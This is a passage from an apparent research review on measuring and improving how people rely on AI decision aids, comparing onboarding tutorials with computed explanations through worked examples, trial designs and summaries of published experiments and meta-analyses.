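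Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting hits, misses and false alarms, and looking at typical and unusual cases separately. A single percentage can be misleading. Suppose doctors have to predict which of the 1,000 labels in the hospital's log are wrong, and 100 of them are. One doctor always expects the aid to be right, and so makes 900 correct predictions. Another expects an error whenever the patient was lying flat under a portable scanner. This doctor catches 50 of the errors but raises 50 false alarms, and so also makes 900 correct predictions. Both score 90%, but only the second has learned anything about where the aid fails.

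Scoring predictions as simply right or wrong can also hide differences when a system has many possible outputs. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, had 69 people predict the moves of an AI agent that played an expanded version of tic-tac-toe. The researchers compared two versions of the agent's explanations and scored each prediction by how far it was from the agent's choice, in the agent's own estimation:

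error = |agent's score for its own move − agent's score for the predicted move|

With this measure, the two versions produced noticeably different results on six of the 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring revealed only one of the six. The difference came from a display of the five moves the agent had rated highest on its last turn. The display helped with three of the predictions. On the other three, the game had just changed direction, and people who relied on the old list did worse. Over a third of the people who had the display praised it, so a satisfaction survey would probably not have revealed that it sometimes led people astray.

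Other tests reveal more about what users believe but take longer to score. In a "glitch detector" task, people look for mistakes in an explanation. For example, a hospital could show doctors the statement "The aid is unreliable with portable scanners" and see whether they object that the aid does well with those scanners when the patient is sitting up. In ShadowBox Lite, people list what is good and bad about an explanation and then compare their list with an expert's. A simpler method is to ask users to imagine situations where the system would make an error.

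The group recommends using more than one method because the results may disagree. It cites one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system didn't predict its behavior better, and another in which people could control a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. These tests can be small, since 10 to 12 representative participants may be enough. If participants' mental models match their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

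### Two ratios for reliance

To measure reliance, researchers have to look at users' decisions, because a doctor may know exactly when an AI aid fails and still accept a wrong label from it at the end of a long shift.

Counting how often users follow right advice and reject wrong advice does not show whether they relied on it, as *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out. If a doctor and the aid both rate an X-ray as urgent, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the aid or would have said "urgent" anyway. The study therefore has users answer before they see the advice and again afterwards, and counts only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ.

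One ratio, relative AI reliance, covers cases where the user starts out wrong and the advice is right:

switching ratio = cases where the user switches to the right advice / all cases where the user was wrong and the advice right

The other, relative self-reliance, covers cases where the user starts out right and the advice is wrong:

resisting ratio = cases where the user keeps the right answer / all cases where the user was right and the advice wrong

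Both measures range from 0 to 1. Nobody should expect users to reach 1 on both, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern a person could recognize.

The ratios leave out more cases when a task has more than two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), people chose among a cold, influenza and dengue. If the patient has dengue, a person who says "cold" and an AI that says "influenza" are both wrong, so the case counts toward neither ratio.

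### A comparison on 100 X-rays

Suppose two groups of doctors each read the same 100 X-rays, first alone and then with the aid's label. One group also sees computed explanations, and the other has taken a tutorial. The numbers are invented, and to keep things simple, both groups give the same first answers:

| First answer and label | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Doctor and aid both right | 72 |
| Only the aid right | 18 |
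| Only the doctor right | 8 |
| Neither right | 2 |

Without the aid, the doctors are right on 72 + 8 = 80 X-rays, and the aid by itself is right on 72 + 18 = 90. If nobody changes an answer that the aid agrees with, a group's final score is 72 plus the number of X-rays on which it correctly switches to the aid's answer or correctly keeps its own.

| | Explanations | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 15 of 18 (83%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
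| Resists wrong advice | 2 of 8 (25%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Adopts the aid's answer after disagreeing | 21 of 26 (81%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Final score | 89 | 90 |

The final scores are similar for both methods, but the trained doctors are much better at telling right advice from wrong. The doctors with explanations mostly just follow the aid. If they had switched to the aid's answer in 21 of the 26 disagreements, chosen at random, they would on average have made 14.5 correct switches and resisted wrong advice 1.5 times, which is almost what they did.

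Adding the two ratios shows this quickly. Doctors who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would switch equally often in both situations, so their ratios would add up to about 1. The sum is 1.08 for the group with explanations and 1.42 for the trained group.

The trained doctors only match the score of the aid working alone, because they reject its correct advice six times. Perfect use of the aid would give a score of 98. Schemmer and colleagues say that people have achieved appropriate reliance only if they and the AI together do better than either would alone. Neither group meets that standard, so the training was not a success.

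The hospital's choice between the two groups should depend on how harmful each mistake is. The doctors with explanations follow wrong advice six times and reject right advice three times, while the trained doctors follow wrong advice twice and reject right advice six times. If following wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the total harm is 6 × 3 + 3 = 21 with explanations and 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 with training, so training is clearly better. If rejecting right advice is more harmful, explanations could be better.

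*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found in an experiment that the ratios moved in opposite directions when explanations included examples. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small rise in overall appropriate reliance but no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people asked for a first answer may anchor on it, and that in many real jobs people see the advice straight away. Without a first answer, researchers can still count how often people accept right and wrong advice, which is much better than reporting accuracy alone. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who accept 30% of its advice and people who accept 90% can both be 60% accurate. The first group rejects every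 wrong recommendation but also most of the right ones, while the second accepts every wrong one.

### A fair test of training against explanations

A hospital that wants to compare the tutorial with heat maps should randomly assign its doctors to four groups, which get the tutorial, the heat maps, both or neither. Random assignment prevents the most eager doctors from all ending up in one group. Without the group that gets neither, the hospital couldn't tell whether the better method helped or just did less harm.

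The group that gets both the tutorial and the heat maps shows whether the two methods interfere. Suppose the tutorial raises the resisting ratio from 40% to 70% among doctors without heat maps, but only from 45% to 50% among doctors with them. The heat maps would then seem to cancel most of the tutorial's benefit, perhaps because they make wrong labels look convincing.

All four groups should spend the same time learning. If only the trained doctors get an extra 20 minutes with the aid, any improvement could come from the additional practice. The others could spend those 20 minutes reading X-rays with the aid's labels, and the groups with heat maps could practice using them. Showing everyone the right answers too would make the test stricter, because people can learn some of the aid's failures from feedback alone. If the doctors' first answers improve, the tutorial has taught them something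 about reading X-rays, which is welcome but isn't better reliance. The hospital should also record how long each decision takes, since heat maps take time to read.

The test needs X-rays of new patients, so that doctors can't rely on memory.

A test of appropriate reliance also needs a realistic share of errors. Schemmer and colleagues tested people on 16 hotel reviews, some of them fake, and chose the reviews so that an AI with 86% accuracy was right on only half. This gave them many more chances to see people resist wrong advice. But because the AI's advice on those reviews was no better than chance, a tutorial that merely made people suspicious could appear to succeed in such a test and still do harm in a hospital. People may also behave differently when a system is wrong more often. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little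 on a less skilled one.

Realistic error rates require a much larger test. In the invented comparison, only 8 of 100 X-rays show whether a doctor can resist wrong advice. The hospital would need about 93 such cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the resisting ratio from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. That means at least 12 doctors per group reading 100 X-rays each, and more in practice, because each doctor's answers tend to be alike.

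A delayed test, perhaps a month later, can show whether doctors are still careful or whether the effect of training soon wore off. Taking the first test is also practice, so some doctors in each group should take only the delayed test.

Finally, the test should include failures that the tutorial didn't teach. A test that covers only patients who were lying flat favors the tutorial, because its author knew to prepare doctors for those cases. Suppose the aid also does badly on X-rays of children, and the tutorial's author never noticed. Heat maps might help doctors catch some of those errors, while doctors who took the tutorial might assume that anything it left out is safe. The hospital should report both ratios separately for taught failures, untaught failures and ordinary fixed-scanner images.

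Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. Such studies are cheaper, but the hospital should test its own doctors with the aid they will use.

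## Trials of tutorials and onboarding

Researchers have run simpler trials than the one described for the hospital, mostly to test whether a lesson about an AI system is better than none.

### Predicting what a system will do

People don't necessarily learn a system's errors by watching it. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) recounts an earlier experiment in which people did not learn to predict an image classifier's performance over several trials. They also tended to assume that it saw images the way they did.

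Linja's students did much better in the digit experiments once they had a rule card and practice. In the test of the driving tutorial, 47 students with driver's licenses each learned two of four rules about the software's typical failures. They then predicted what the car would do in 12 videos, three for each rule. They scored 30% higher for the rules they had learned than for the other two.

Each student took part in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to one group being more able. Linja also hoped that the rules would teach students how the software behaves in general, but this didn't fully work, because students did worse on the two rules they hadn't learned. They may have done a little better on those two than complete beginners would have, but Linja had no such group to compare them with.

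None of these experiments measured reliance. Even in the driving test, Linja told students to write what the car would do, not what they would do as the driver. Someone could correctly predict that the car will stay in the middle of the road and still take over too late.

### An algorithm for choosing examples

Linja chose the rules and examples by hand. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) chose examples with an algorithm based on a simple model of how people learn.

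In this model, people start with a habit for deciding when to use the AI's answer. From each example, they learn what to do in similar cases, up to a certain distance, called the example's radius. If a new case falls within the radius of one or more examples, they follow those lessons and give the closest examples the most weight. Otherwise they follow their original habit.

The algorithm needs a set of past cases whose correct answers are known. For each case, it works out whether the person or the AI is likely to do better. It then looks for the example and radius that would prevent the most errors and adds them to the lesson. It repeats this search, taking into account what the person would have learned so far. The researchers can also require that most or all of the cases within a radius call for the same choice.

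What people should learn depends heavily on their starting habits. A doctor who ignores the X-ray aid would make 120 more correct decisions on the hospital's 1,000 images after learning to follow it on images from fixed scanners. A doctor who already follows it everywhere would gain nothing from that lesson, but would make 30 more correct decisions after learning to ignore it on images of patients lying flat.

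Choosing examples one at a time may not produce the best possible set. However, Mozannar and colleagues proved that if all the cases within each radius call for the same choice, then

errors prevented ≥ (1 − 1/e) × errors that the best set would prevent

For people who learn exactly as the model assumes, a lesson chosen this way would prevent at least 63 errors if the best lesson of the same length would prevent 100, since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. With a simulated learner of this kind, four examples raised accuracy on a photo classification task from 91% to 96%.

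Real people learned much less. In the experiment, 150 crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let an AI answer for them. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others. Fifty people studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. For each one, they answered the question, saw the right answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting examples and some typical words from similar passages, and wrote down a lesson about when to use the AI. Another 50 studied examples chosen with LIME, without the contrasting pairs. The last 50 had no teaching but, unlike the other two groups, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

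Everyone then answered 15 new questions. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how well the words in their answers matched the right answers. It averaged 58.2 with the algorithm's examples, 52.9 with the LIME examples and 57.6 with no teaching. The algorithm's examples gave no real advantage overall, although they may have made up for people not seeing the AI's answers.

Half of the people who studied the algorithm's examples wrote accurate lessons, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The lessons may work when people learn them, or careful workers may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

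More worryingly, people who had written accurate lessons about where the AI failed rarely used them when deciding whether to press the button and leave a question to the AI, even though the lessons were on the screen. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so someone who pressed the button at random would score about 47% on the questions they left to it. These people scored 53%, which isn't clearly better than chance. Perhaps they couldn't tell which topic a question belonged to, or they pressed the button to save effort.

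### Rules in plain language

Because so many people had drawn the wrong lesson from the examples, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software write the lessons. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* describes their five-step method.

1. People do the task alone and then with the AI, without any lessons. The researchers record their answers and when they choose to use the AI's answer.

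2. A model converts each case into an embedding. For images, they used a model that puts pictures and text in the same space, so a photo of a highway at night lies close to the words "highway at night".

3. An algorithm searches this space for regions where people make the wrong choice about using the AI. A region can't be too small or too large, and most of the cases in it should call for the same choice. The algorithm looks for the region with the largest gain:

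 gain = people's errors with their present habits − their errors if they followed the rule

 It then adds this region to the list and searches for the next one.

4. A large language model describes each region. It gets captions for 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside, and writes a short description of what sets the first group apart. The software then looks for a case outside the region that fits the description well and a case inside that fits it badly. It adds both to the lists and asks the language model to try again.

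5. People learn the rules. For each region, they try one case with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

One region contained images of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway and the darkness but not the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. After the software found a picture of a busy city street at night that seemed to fit the description, the language model added that the highway was uncongested. The same correction could help a human author whose rule about portable scanners is too broad.

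It's less clear that the algorithm finds the right regions. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on artificial data, where they had decided in advance which regions were difficult for the AI and for people. They scored how well the algorithm's regions matched the true ones, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On road images it scored only 0.02. A region can be useful without matching a true one exactly, but a tutorial author should check the descriptions on new cases before teaching them, as with any pattern from an error log.

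### Traffic lights and exam questions

In the first trial of these rules, crowdworkers judged whether blurred photos taken from a car contained a traffic light. An object detection model gave its answer, a confidence score and a box around any light it found. Each condition had 50 people, who each judged 20 photos.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
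| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| People with AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% |
| People with AI, advice shown with each photo | 81.4% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer per 20 photos. This effect was medium-sized, a little over half the standard deviation between people, and statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People also spent less time on each photo after the lessons, 5.9 seconds compared with 7.8. With lessons, people and AI together did better than either did alone, which is rare in this field.

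Everyone in the trial, including the group without lessons, first saw a card with the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy, including its accuracy in different conditions. The trial therefore tested what the lessons added to the card. Some of the card was hard to use. For example, it listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% on photos with none, but people were trying to find out whether there were any lights.

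The simpler lessons used regions from Domino, the slice discovery algorithm that Johnson and colleagues tested, and gave feedback on each example without describing the region. They didn't significantly improve results over no lessons, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the full lessons did more than familiarize people with the task. But results for the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the trial doesn't show that the descriptions or the better regions helped.

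The lessons also made people press the button to use the AI's answer more often, on 26% of photos compared with 17%. These percentages combine right and wrong advice, which the two reliance ratios separate.

In the second trial, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. People alone got 52.8% right and the AI alone got 72.9%. People working with the AI got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. Those who saw the advice with each question but had no lessons got 69.8% right and took about six seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction.

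Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons didn't help. One is that the AI was so much better than the people. The other is that its explanations sometimes made clear that it couldn't find an answer, which already warned people to think for themselves.

### Descriptions of failures during the task

Lessons don't help if people forget them when they need them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, avoided this problem by showing people a description whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. The descriptions contain the same sort of information as a tutorial, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time", although this method isn't onboarding.

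The researchers recruited 225 crowdworkers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and the descriptions. Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that they were right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 cases that came with a description.

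People with the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate on the reviews and about 8 points more accurate on the birds than people without AI. On the satellite images, people without AI were right about 90% of the time, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference. But people with the descriptions weren't significantly more accurate overall on any of the tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers.

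One group of birds contained two kinds of woodpecker, which the AI usually confused. People working alone could tell them apart fairly well, but people who saw the AI's answers did much worse. People who also saw the descriptions did about as well as those working alone. This is good evidence that telling people about an AI's failure can stop them from following its wrong answers.

In the fake-review task, the descriptions did not make people more accurate on the reviews they applied to. People working without the AI were right only 56% of the time, so a warning that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them choose an answer. Yet only two answers were possible. If people had reversed the AI's answer whenever they saw a description and accepted it otherwise, they would have been right on 7 of those 10 reviews and 19 of the other 20, or 87% overall. Instead, every group averaged below the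 AI's own 73%. The descriptions might have worked better with a plain instruction to choose the opposite answer.

Trust ratings didn't change in any task, even the one with the woodpeckers.

### General lessons, and lessons about oneself

The lessons so far each describe a particular system's failures. Chiang and Yin tried a brief, more general lesson on how a machine learning model's performance can vary between kinds of data. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, the lesson reduced people's over-reliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. Such a lesson could help with failures that nobody has discovered yet. A doctor who knows that an X-ray aid was trained only on adults might be careful with a child's X-ray, even if the lesson didn't mention children.

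A lesson can also teach the task itself. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes tutorials that teach people the patterns a model has learned for telling fake reviews from genuine ones. People then judge new reviews without the model's help, and their results are compared with those of a group that got no training. If such a tutorial works, people get better at spotting fakes, a skill Cabrera and colleagues' participants also needed, but they aren't taught where the model fails.

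*Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial that taught users about their own mistakes. The 249 participants answered logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. The tutorial clearly improved people's estimates of how well they were doing, but the overall improvement in appropriate reliance and accuracy was small and not statistically significant.

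The average doesn't show that people who had overestimated themselves began to rely on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underestimated themselves began to rely on it less appropriately. The researchers suggest that the second group felt superior to the AI after learning how good they were. That is plausible, and it's a good reason not to give everyone the same lesson about their abilities.

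Chance might also have contributed. People who overestimate themselves have often just had an unlucky run of questions, and people who underestimate themselves have often had a lucky one. Even without a tutorial, the first group would then tend to do better on the next questions and the second group worse. One could test this by checking whether the same changes occur among over- and underestimators who get no tutorial.

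In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza and colleagues taught people how a music recommender worked. Choosing songs has no single right answer, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can recognize wrong advice.

### Does the subject of the lesson explain the results?

The trials can be sorted by what they taught:

| Trial | What people learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linja, digits | The system's failures | 91% of predictions correct, 74% without training |
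| Linja, driving | The system's failures | Scores 30% higher than on untaught rules |
| Mozannar and colleagues, Wikipedia questions | The system's strengths and failures | No overall gain |
| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights | When to use the system | 82.6% correct, 77.2% without lessons |
| Mozannar and colleagues, exam questions | When to use the system | No gain |
| Chiang and Yin | How models fail in general | Less over-reliance on unfamiliar data |
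| Kulesza and colleagues | The system's mechanism | Better understanding, which went with better results |
| *Knowing About Knowing* | The user's own mistakes | No significant overall gain |

These trials are weak evidence that people should learn about the system rather than about themselves. The only lesson about users' own mistakes had no significant overall effect, but that is a single trial, and lessons about systems produced anything from a large gain to none. Only one trial here covered the mechanism, too. The most useful comparison is between the traffic light and exam trials, which used the same method to create the same kind of lesson but got different results, so what people learned about can't explain the difference.

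The difference between the two trials may be partly due to chance. The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points in one trial and lowered it by 0.6 points in the other, a difference of 6 points. Given the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0 to 12 points. The exam trial's result is also consistent with a real gain of up to about 4 points.

If the difference is real, it is better explained by whether people could outperform the AI where it failed. With the traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so there were probably many photos on which people should trust themselves. On the exam questions, the AI was 20 points better on average, so people would have gained by ignoring it on a topic only if it did far worse than usual there or they did far better.

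Cabrera and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since a warning helped with woodpeckers, which people could tell apart, but not with reviews, which they couldn't judge. The earlier arithmetic for the X-ray aid fits it too.

People must also act on the lesson. Those who wrote accurate lessons about the Wikipedia AI mostly didn't, even though its failures were very simple. Linja's high scores may therefore be weak evidence about reliance. A trial that measured both prediction and reliance in the same people would show how much of the ability to predict carries over to reliance.

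To find out whether the subject of a lesson matters, researchers would have to compare lessons about a system's failures, its mechanism and users' own mistakes in a single trial, preferably with professionals and a delayed test. Linja tested students, and Mozannar and Cabrera tested crowdworkers, all soon after the lesson or while the descriptions were on the screen. Professionals might gain more than these participants did. A history teacher who can answer 80% of history questions alone has reason to ignore an AI that gets 65% right, while someone who can answer only half should follow it.

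## Trials of computed explanations, and comparisons with training

Nearly all trials of lessons compare people who took a lesson with people who didn't, so they can't show whether training works better than computed explanations. Researchers have tested computed explanations far more often than lessons. In most of these trials, some people see an AI's advice alone and others see the same advice with an explanation.

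### Explanations can make people agree with an AI

In many early trials, explanations made people more accurate, but the AI was usually much better at the task than they were, so the explanations could have helped just by persuading people to follow it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test.

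Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. No algorithm could produce sensible explanations for the law questions, so a researcher wrote short arguments for the answers. After each case, everyone found out whether their own answer was right.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time. No explanation, not even one written by a person, improved accuracy significantly over the confidence score alone on any of the tasks.

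The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's mistakes and became wary of it.

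The confidence score was also hard to improve on as a guide to the AI's mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made 8 mistakes, 7 of them among the 25 reviews it was least sure about, so someone who checked only those 25 would catch nearly all of them. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single outputs with explanations of the whole model, for loan approvals and job applications. The AI's confidence was again the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance.

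Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, appropriate reliance rose by only 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

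Explanations may also make people both less and more likely to accept an AI's wrong advice, through different routes. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. Explanations were directly linked to fewer acceptances of wrong advice. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible, which was linked to more acceptances.

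### Explanations can make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people rely too much on an AI when checking its answer takes about as much effort as doing the task. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

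In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a path through it, but in a large maze, following a drawn path is much easier than searching for one.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right" and so on) didn't reduce over-reliance. In a small follow-up, the software turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit, but they had only about 45 chances in total, so the true rate could still be 5% or more.

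People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. This fits the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when c < p × L. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents a maze with the 50-cent bonus and 0.2 cents with the 1-cent bonus.

Everyone in these experiments first practiced with the AI, saw it make mistakes on a fifth of the practice mazes and got feedback on every answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues added this training because people in their pilot studies behaved erratically until they knew the AI. No group skipped the training, so the experiments can't show whether the drawn path would have helped untrained people.

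### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal's experiment, offer a way to reconcile these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A path through a maze does this, and so does a highlighted sentence from a trusted source when the question is where Einstein was born. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to check whether the rest of the review is negative.

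An explanation can also show that the AI has made an obvious mistake, but Fok and Weld think this rarely helps. An AI often gives a wrong answer for a believable reason, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. If the reason looks bad, the answer may still be right, and the user may wrongly reject it. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

Wrong explanations may also do lasting harm when the AI's advice is correct. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, such explanations led participants to adopt faulty ways of reasoning, and they still reasoned badly when they later worked without the AI.

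Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern is weaker evidence than if someone had classified the explanations beforehand.

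Other results are more favorable. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, expected explanations to help because people otherwise struggle to check a prediction against what they know about the subject. That is close to Fok and Weld's view. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations improved people's results on an optimization task, with no sign of over-reliance. Unlike in the mazes, people did about equally well with each format.

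By this argument, a heat map is little help with the X-ray aid, because a doctor can't tell from a red patch whether the patient is ill. If the aid instead drew a line where it measured the width of the heart, the doctor could check the measurement, but not whether a heart that wide means disease in a patient who is lying flat.

Fok and Weld also give a reason to train people, although they don't test it. They point out that a camera's automatic exposure usually works well but can go wrong in snow, where experienced photographers override it. The photographers don't need an explanation of each exposure, because they recognize the situation. A cognitive tutorial is meant to teach this sort of knowledge.

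### Meta-analyses of explanations

Meta-analyses combine results from many experiments by putting them on a common scale. The ones here mostly use Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

A g of 0.2 is a small effect, and 0.5 is a medium one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on both.

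Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. These results agree with the trials of lessons, where the lessons seemed to help most when people could do better than the AI.

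The result for explanations mostly comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have used harder tasks or worse AI systems, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles that more directly examines what explanations add to an AI's advice, with 7,706 participants in that comparison. The added benefit was small on average, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The benefit didn't differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

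In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspected that explanations had done badly because people had no chance to learn from them. They reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback about the right answers. Only ten of the papers included groups with feedback.

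Without feedback, people who got explanations did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). With feedback, they seemed to do better (g = 0.30), although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. This suggests that people can learn which explanations to believe if they find out when the AI was wrong, as they do in a good tutorial.

However, none of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about the ten papers may explain the difference. The measure may also overstate how much explanations help. In Bansal's experiment, people with feedback and explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. That counts as a success, but people with feedback and a confidence score did just as well without explanations.

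### Training and explanations in the same experiment

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) compared a tutorial at the start with explanations along the way. Eighty students played patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated diagnosis system over six imaginary weeks. The system first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. When the symptoms got worse, it ordered more tests and changed its diagnosis to celiac disease.

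One group started with a tutorial explaining that the system begins with the most likely diagnosis and can therefore be wrong. The tutorial included a case where the first diagnosis was right and one where it was wrong. A second group had no tutorial but saw a chart each week with the probability of each disease and the reasons for the system's decision. A third group got neither.

The weekly explanations made people more satisfied while the system's diagnosis was changing. The tutorial did little for satisfaction during that period, although it had warned people about such changes. At the end, both groups reported a better understanding than the third group of why the diagnosis had changed. Alam and Mueller write that the tutorial gave people a better overall understanding, but their figures show no significant difference in understanding between the tutorial and the weekly explanations.

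This tutorial taught a limit of the system, as a cognitive tutorial should. But the students only rated the system, and a patient who is less satisfied after a wrong diagnosis may be reacting sensibly.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, by Lai, Liu and Tan, measured decisions in three experiments, each with 480 crowdworkers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The simpler of the two models classified 86% of the reviews correctly. People who took a tutorial read guidelines for spotting fakes, studied ten reviews with the model's most important words highlighted, or did both. Some people also saw such highlights on the new reviews during the test.

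| Experiment | Neither | Tutorial only | Highlights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first experiment, people who took a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, somewhat more often than people who didn't. In the second, everyone took a tutorial, and red highlights for "fake" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's answer didn't help significantly. In the third, everyone saw highlights, and those who had also taken a tutorial did better.

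So highlights and tutorials each helped when added to the other. But no experiment compared a tutorial alone with highlights alone, so the experiments don't show which works better.

The tutorials also taught people to spot fakes, not the model's errors, so they weren't cognitive tutorials. The model had been right about all ten example reviews. In a smaller study beforehand, some people memorized words that the model associates with fakes, such as "Chicago". All the reviews were of Chicago hotels, and the word could mean something quite different in a review of a New York hotel. Lai and colleagues say that better tutorials should show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

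Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues came closest to the four-group design in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*. They sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt with an AI assistant and told them to pick only edible mushrooms. Each person got explanations of the AI's answers, an educational intervention, both or neither. In *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers*, an overview of this and two related studies, Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues (2023) report that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust and so to better decisions.

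That counts in favor of computed explanations and against the expectation that training works better, but it doesn't show that explanations are better than cognitive tutorials. An educational intervention can represent a cognitive tutorial only if it teaches people where the AI fails and lets them practice on cases.

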